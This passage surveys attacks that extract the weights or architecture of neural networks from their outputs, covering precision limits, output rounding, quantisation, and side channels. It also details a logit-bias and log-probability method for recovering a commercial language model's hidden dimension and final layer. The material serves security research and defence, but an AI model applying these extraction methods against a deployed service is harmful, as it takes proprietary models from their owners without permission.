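When a service is built on an open-weight model, its architecture is usually known, because developers publish a configuration file along with the weights. Anyone can download the original model, so the target of an attack is usually a fine-tuned version, which a company has trained further on its own data without changing the layer widths. The attacker then starts with the architecture and a rough approximation of the weights. None of the attacks described so far uses such an approximation.

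Image services often use standard architectures too, such as VGG-11 or ResNet-18. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact architecture, on the grounds that architectures are often public or easy to infer.

The assumption that the attacker knows the architecture is false for most proprietary language models. OpenAI withheld the architecture, including the model's size, from its GPT-4 technical report (2023), and its GPT-5 system card (2025) gives no layer count or widths. Attackers have nevertheless measured one width of several proprietary models, using a method that does not rely on kinks.

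### Piecewise linearity in vision networks and transformers

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are piecewise linear because they use ReLU activations, and convolution and pooling preserve piecewise linearity. Batch normalisation also preserves it in a finished network, which uses stored statistics instead of those of the current training batch. It then multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another, so the attacker can merge it into the neighbouring layer. ResNet-18's skip connections are piecewise linear too, but the method for recovering convolutional architectures excludes them.

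Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are curved in three places in each block. The feed-forward layer usually has gated units, which multiply two branches together. Attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, computes its mixing weights with exponentials and multiplies them by vectors that also depend on the input. The third source of curvature is normalisation. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector of $d$ numbers by its root-mean-square size:

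$$N(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\lVert x\rVert^2/d}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A trained scale for each coordinate follows.

For $d=2$ and $\epsilon=0$, when the first coordinate of $x$ goes from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5 and the second stays at 1, the first coordinate of $N(x)$ goes from 0.632 to 1 to 1.177. The second difference is $-0.191$, although no neuron has switched. A transformer would therefore not be piecewise linear even with ReLU feed-forward layers.

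Normalisation also limits the inputs an attacker can give the feed-forward layer. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, point out that $N(x)$ always lies inside a ball of radius $\sqrt d$. If a ReLU neuron's hyperplane misses the part of this ball that inputs can reach, the neuron is always active or always inactive, and the attacker can't recover it separately. Such neurons also cause trouble for attacks on deep ReLU networks, but here no input can make them switch.

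An attention layer's outputs also determine its weights less fully than a ReLU layer's do. Each attention head compares tokens using a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$, which affect the scores only through the product $QK^{\mathsf T}$. For any invertible matrix $P$, replacing $Q$ by $QP$ and $K$ by $KP^{-\mathsf T}$ leaves this product unchanged. An attacker can therefore hope to recover only the products, which Zheng and colleagues call effective parameters, but these are enough to reproduce the block.

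### Layer widths in three networks

Three well-known networks meet the width conditions to different degrees. The first is the clothing classifier in PyTorch's beginner tutorial, which has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons each, and ten outputs. The second is VGG-11 with its standard channel counts, applied to the $32\times32$ colour images of CIFAR-10. The third is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model that Alibaba released in 2025. According to its configuration file, it has 36 blocks, each with a feed-forward layer that expands a vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288 and then shrinks it back.

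| | PyTorch tutorial network | VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 | Qwen3-8B, one feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input width, $d_0$ | 784 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| First hidden width, $d_1$ | 512 | 65,536 | 12,288 |
| Second hidden width, $d_2$ | 512 | 32,768 | None |
| $d_1\le d_0$ | Yes | No | No |
| Contractive | Yes | No | No |
| $d_2\ge3.5\,d_1$ | No, the ratio is 1 | No, the ratio is 0.5 | Doesn't apply |

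The tutorial network would need 1,792 neurons in its second layer to reach the ratio of 3.5, but attacks have succeeded far below that ratio. Its first layer is narrower than its input, so the attacker can find that layer's signs. The network's widths therefore do not prevent an attack.

Networks for tabular data are more often expansive, because a table may have only a few dozen columns. The default neural network classifier in the Python library scikit-learn has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons. On a table with 30 columns, $d_1$ is more than three times $d_0$, so the sign test that changes one neuron at a time fails. Daniely and Granot's method still copies the function, because it works at any width when there is one hidden layer.

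VGG-11's first layer applies 64 kernels at 1,024 positions, which makes it 21 times as wide as the input. Pooling then reduces the 65,536 values to 16,384, and the second convolutional layer expands them to 32,768. Daniely and Granot's theorem doesn't cover this network, and the 3.5 ratio has no particular meaning for it. The expansion is less of an obstacle than it appears, because the kernels are shared and the first layer therefore has only 64 unknown signs.

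The ratio does not apply to Qwen3-8B. The model adds each feed-forward layer's output to the layer's input, then applies normalisation and attention again, so there is no second ReLU layer to compare with the first. The threefold expansion isn't what protects the model either, since Zheng and colleagues recovered blocks whose feed-forward layer was four times as wide as its input.

### Sixteen-bit arithmetic

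The standard attacks may still fail on a network that meets every structural condition if the network computes in 16 bits, as many deployed models do. A float16 number has ten binary digits after the leading digit, so neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. Alibaba distributes Qwen3-8B in bfloat16, which has only seven such digits, so neighbouring numbers are eight times as far apart.

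Suppose the three outputs in a second difference are between 1 and 2, and each is off by up to half the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers. Since the middle output counts twice, the total error can reach twice the spacing, or about 0.002 in float16. To measure the second difference to within 1%, the attacker needs it to be about 0.2. In 64-bit arithmetic, $4.4\times10^{-14}$ would be enough. The second difference is proportional to the step length, so float16 requires a step about four trillion times as long, which is much more likely to cross another neuron's kink.

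This calculation counts only the rounding of the final output, but a network that runs in float16 also rounds inside every layer. *Finite-Precision Error Analysis of Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies how such errors affect the attacks. As Zheng and colleagues explain, taking differences and then solving linear equations can amplify the errors, and doing the later calculations in higher precision can't restore digits that the network never returned.

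Abad and colleagues tested small networks with one hidden layer. At float16, only 2.4% of the attempted crossings of a single kink were usable in networks with random weights, and 1.1% in networks trained on handwritten digits. Even at the usable crossings in the trained networks, the standard method's median error corresponded to an angle of about 48 degrees between the recovered and true weight vectors. Their most careful method reduced the angle to about 7 degrees in networks with random weights, but it did worse than the standard method in trained networks.

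The obvious remedy is to take longer steps, but the attacker must then be able to tell when a step has crossed a kink. Abad and colleagues lengthened each step until the slope appeared to change. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of the 14,400 steps they checked had crossed a kink. In 32-bit arithmetic, 55% had crossed one in random networks and 44% in trained networks, because rounding errors hid the change in slope.

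Zheng and colleagues show that an attack can succeed despite low precision. They recovered complete transformer blocks that ran in 16-bit arithmetic, including attention, normalisation and either ReLU or gated feed-forward layers. Their attack estimates each component from outputs at chosen inputs, then adjusts all the parameters together to fit the block's outputs, so the result doesn't depend on any single small difference. The largest gated block has 1,049,088 parameters, and most runs on it took 268,088 queries. Each query returned 256 numbers, so these runs had about 65 measurements per parameter.

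| Arithmetic | Spacing just above 1 | Usable crossings in trained networks (Abad and colleagues) | Largest output error of a recovered block (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | $2.2\times10^{-16}$ | 99% | $2.2\times10^{-15}$ |
| 32-bit | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | 97% | $5.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | Not tested | 0.82% |

The block errors are relative to the size of the output. The recovered weights were less accurate than the outputs, and in the largest ReLU block at bfloat16, the worst neuron was off by 3.1%. The experiments used random weights and a single block, so they don't show that fitting would work on a deep trained network.

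*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* gives three reasons why the polynomial-time black-box attacks don't apply to the models it studies: the models are convolutional, they are expansive, and they compute in 16 bits. The first two reasons are now weaker, since other attacks have recovered convolutional and expansive networks. 16-bit arithmetic is still a serious obstacle for attacks that locate individual kinks. Size is also an obstacle, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have far more neurons than the networks that black-box attacks have recovered completely.

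### Quantised weights

Owners often quantise a network, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. This is separate from doing the arithmetic at low precision. Most of the weights in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, are stored at a little over four bits each.

Quantisation changes a ReLU network into a slightly different ReLU network. If that network computes in 64 bits, the attacker can still measure its kinks and recover the rounded weights. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that the 2020 attack still worked on almost all their small test networks with weights rounded to 16 bits, but stopped working at 8 bits.

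Coarse quantization weakens the argument that trained networks are in general position. That argument relies on weights being able to take any value, but a four-bit weight can take at most 16 values, up to a scale shared with neighbouring weights. Quantization also rounds some weights to exactly zero, which causes the same problem as pruning.

Whole-number arithmetic can even help an attacker, as in the overflow attack by Zhang and colleagues.

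### Rounding the outputs

An owner can keep the model's arithmetic at full precision and round only the outputs. Noman and colleagues tested this for a course project at MIT in 2026. They rounded each output to the nearest multiple of $s=2^{1-N}$, where $N$ is the number of bits. The 2020 attack recovered eight of nine networks at 64 bits and none at 32 bits or fewer.

At 32 bits, the rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion on average. This is about a million times larger than the rounding errors of 64-bit arithmetic, although Noman and colleagues mistakenly describe it as smaller. Very few customers would notice a change of this size.

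They then adapted the attack by making its steps as long as possible instead of as short as possible. Rounding turns the output along a line into a staircase, and the attacker counts stairs. If the output is $n_+$ steps of size $s$ at a distance $R$ in one direction and $n_-$ steps at the same distance the other way, the slope is approximately

$$\frac{s\,(n_+-n_-)}{2R},$$

with an error of at most $s/(2R)$. Suppose the true slope is 3 and $s$ is 0.001. With $R=0.0001$, the output changes by 0.0006, so the attacker sees either no stair or one. With $R=0.02$, it changes by 120 stairs and the error is below 1%.

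The attack quadruples $R$ until it counts at least 64 stairs, and checks the midpoint to confirm that the line hasn't bent. It then takes the difference between the gradients on the two sides of a kink to obtain the neuron's weights. Noman and colleagues ran it on six networks, three of shape 20-10-1 and three of shape 40-20-1.

| Bits | Rounding step | Networks recovered, out of six |
|---|---|---|
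| 20 or more | $1.9\times10^{-6}$ or less | 6 |
| 18 | $7.6\times10^{-6}$ | 5 |
| 16 | $3.1\times10^{-5}$ | 1 |
| 14 or fewer | $1.2\times10^{-4}$ or more | 0 |

These results suggest that reporting outputs to six decimal places, or about 21 bits if the outputs are around 1, gives little protection to such a small network. Four decimal places, or about 14 bits, stopped this attack.

Noman and colleagues set a lenient standard for success, counting a copy as useful if its average error was less than half the average size of the output. At 32 bits, the best copies had errors of only about one part in 10,000. They also report a preliminary success on a 10-15-15-1 network at 8 bits. This result is surprising because the attack failed at 14 bits on networks with one hidden layer, and it needs confirmation.

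A larger network should be safer at the same level of rounding, because its linear regions tend to be smaller and leave less room for long steps. But the attack uses only one output and doesn't fit all the measurements together as Zheng and colleagues do, so four decimal places is the limit of this one attack, and a better one may get past it.

### What an interface accepts and returns

Most services don't accept arbitrary real inputs. An image usually has whole-number brightness values from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is about 0.004. The 2020 attack takes steps hundreds of times smaller. It also searches far outside the range of values that an ordinary image upload can contain. An attacker can still compare slopes over longer steps within the allowed range, but will miss any neuron that doesn't switch within that range.

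Text inputs are even more restrictive. A language model converts each token into a fixed vector, and customers can choose only the tokens. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so an attacker can choose among that many vectors at each position but can't make a small change to any of them.

Services also differ in what they return. Biswas and colleagues distinguish five kinds of output: the winning label, the label with its probability, the few most likely classes with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw outputs. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The full set of probabilities is nearly as useful as the raw outputs, unless the service rounds them too heavily.

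Query limits matter most for deeper networks and for attackers who see only labels. At 100 queries a second, the three million queries for the 784-128-1 network of 2020 would take about eight hours, and the 300 million for the classifier with eight layers of eight neurons would take five weeks. Chen and colleagues' label-only attack used 1.8 billion queries on the second layer of a network with 64 neurons per layer, which would take nearly seven months. A limit of a few thousand queries a day per account would make all three attacks impractical for a single customer, although an attacker could open many accounts.

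### Finding a language model's hidden dimension

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted exact information from commercial language models. Their attack relies on the shape of the final layer and does not require small steps, continuous inputs or ReLU.

A language model ends by multiplying a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension, by a matrix $W$. This gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has $l$ tokens, $W$ has $l$ rows and $d$ columns, and $l$ is usually much larger than $d$. Qwen3-8B, for example, has $l=151{,}936$ and $d=4{,}096$, so every list of 151,936 logits it produces is a linear combination of the same 4,096 columns.

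To use this, the attacker sends $n$ different prompts and puts the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix:

$$Z=W\,\bigl(h_1\;h_2\;\cdots\;h_n\bigr).$$

The rank of $Z$, its number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed $d$. Once $n$ is larger than $d$, the rank stops growing, and its final value is the hidden dimension.

In a tiny model with four tokens and $d=2$, three prompts might give the logits $(1,2,3,0)$, $(3,1,4,5)$ and $(-1,1,0,-3)$. The third vector is 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. If the logits from every further prompt are also a linear combination of the first two vectors, the attacker concludes that $d=2$, whatever the rest of the model looks like.

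Rounding errors add small independent components to the outputs, so the rank of $Z$ is never exactly $d$. The attacker therefore computes the singular values of $Z$, which measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction. The first $d$ are large, and the rest drop sharply to the level of the rounding errors. 16-bit arithmetic doesn't hide this drop, because the signal is spread over thousands of complete logit vectors.

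The method can underestimate $d$ if the vectors $h$ have very small components in some directions. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues obtained 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension is 768. Their results for several larger open models were within two of the true value.

The same calculation determines $W$ up to right-multiplication by an unknown invertible $d\times d$ matrix, since the large singular directions span the same space as the columns of $W$. An attacker can't determine $W$ more precisely from this layer alone, because replacing $W$ by $WG$ and every $h$ by $G^{-1}h$ gives the same logits for any invertible $G$.

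Commercial interfaces didn't return complete logit vectors, so the attackers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers add a bias to the logit of any token they chose. The log-probability of token $i$ is

$$\log p_i=z_i-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which brings them into the top five along with a reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability from each of theirs cancels the softmax sum, and subtracting $B$ leaves $z_i-z_{\text{ref}}$. The next query does the same for four more tokens.

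The attacker can find $d$ without using the whole vocabulary, because a block of $Z$ with slightly more than $d$ tokens and slightly more than $d$ prompts generally has the same rank as $Z$. For $d=1{,}024$, a block of 1,100 by 1,100 would take about 300,000 queries.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for OpenAI's Ada and 2,048 for Babbage, and recovered the final matrices of both for under $20. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld the number at OpenAI's request, and they estimated that recovering the model's final matrix would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently used the same property to estimate gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

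OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to make the attack harder. One effective measure is to stop customers from combining logit biases with log-probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities while still allowing logit biases isn't enough, because an attacker who sees only the most likely token can still measure another token's logit by adjusting its bias until the most likely token changes, though this takes more queries.

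The attack recovers one width and one layer. It doesn't find the number of blocks, the width of the feed-forward layers or the number of attention heads. It can't be repeated on the preceding layer because that layer isn't a linear map into a larger space.

### What separates the transformer attacks from production models

Researchers have since extracted larger parts of transformers, but under conditions that production interfaces don't offer. Zheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows all the transformer block's dimensions, can input any vectors within a size limit instead of tokens, and sees the complete output vector for the last token. Their blocks also have no positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the sequence.

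They compare their attack with one from November 2026 that covers several layers and handles a known positional encoding. However, that attack needs the final vectors for every token and high-precision outputs, and it was tested on small synthetic models.

In principle, the rank method could supply part of what the block attacks need, because an attacker who knows $W$ up to an invertible matrix can convert logits into final hidden vectors, up to the same unknown matrix. But the block attacks require the actual vectors, and the attacker could still only use tokens as inputs. A production model also has dozens of blocks between the input tokens and the final hidden vectors, and in 16-bit arithmetic, errors in each recovered block would carry over to the next.

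### Recurrent and graph networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden vector from each step to the next. In the simplest ReLU version,

$$h_t=\sigma(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b),$$

and the same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every step. Unrolled over 1,000 steps, this looks like a network with 1,000 hidden layers, far deeper than any that the attacks on feedforward networks can handle.

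Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, avoid this depth by choosing inputs for which the network behaves like a much shallower feedforward one. The depth of this equivalent network depends on the number of recurrent layers, not the length of the sequence. They recovered five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, from raw outputs and from labels, and extended one raw-output experiment from sequences of 20 steps to 1,024.

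Recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step, which creates a difficulty that feedforward networks don't have. For example, suppose a network has one neuron with $h_t=\sigma(x_t+0.5\,h_{t-1})$. An attack on two consecutive steps might recover the first hidden value at twice its true scale and the second at its true scale. The recovered recurrent weight is then 0.25, which is correct between those two steps but wrong if the attacker uses it at every step. With many neurons, the attack may also recover them in a different order at each step. Wei and colleagues therefore align the scales and orders before reusing the weights.

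Many deployed recurrent networks are LSTMs or GRUs. These multiply signals by sigmoid gates, so they aren't piecewise linear, and an attack on ReLU networks doesn't carry over directly.

Graph networks process data about connected items, such as papers that cite each other. Each layer of a graph convolutional network averages the values of each item's neighbours, multiplies the averages by a shared weight matrix, and applies a ReLU. If the graph is fixed and known, the averaging is linear, so the whole network is piecewise linear, much like a convolutional network with an irregular pattern of connections.

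The best-known graph network, introduced by Kipf and Welling in 2017, has 1,433 inputs per paper and 16 hidden neurons, so it easily satisfies $d_1\le d_0$. But the inputs only record which words a paper contains, so an attacker could not change them in small steps if a service enforced this format. Graph networks with attention are not piecewise linear, for the same reason that transformers are not.

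### Side channels

An attacker who has the device that runs a network can learn about the network through side channels, without relying on its outputs. Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as its power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing. This matters for cameras, drones and vehicles that run trained models on hardware customers own.

Most parameter-recovery attacks assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, and side channels are a practical way to learn it. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* cites earlier work that identified layer types, activation functions and other settings from physical measurements of hardware, including graphics processors. Keeping the architecture secret therefore gives little protection when the attacker can open and measure the device.

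Recovering the weights this way is much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees a noise-free signal that depends on how many bits change each time the network adds a product to a running sum. The attacker tries every possible value of a weight, predicts the signal for each and keeps the best match. The same kind of attack breaks the AES cipher with fewer than ten recordings, but 150,000 weren't enough to recover every weight of a trained eight-layer CIFAR-10 network exactly.

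Rounding is one reason two candidate weights may produce the same signal on every recording, which leaves the attacker unable to choose between them. In float16, a weight and its nearest neighbour give the same product for about a quarter of the inputs. Even when the products differ, adding a small product to a much larger sum often erases the difference.

A working copy needs far fewer recordings than an exact one. Assuming no noise, about 5,000 recordings were enough to match the accuracy of the eight-layer network and 20,000 were enough for VGG-11, but 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million recordings.

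Physical measurements may be more useful when combined with queries. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes an attack by Coqueret and colleagues (2026) that uses electromagnetic measurements to see whether individual ReLU neurons are active, and the mathematical attack to recover the weights. An attacker who can see when a neuron switches doesn't have to infer it from a tiny change in the output, the step that low precision makes hardest.
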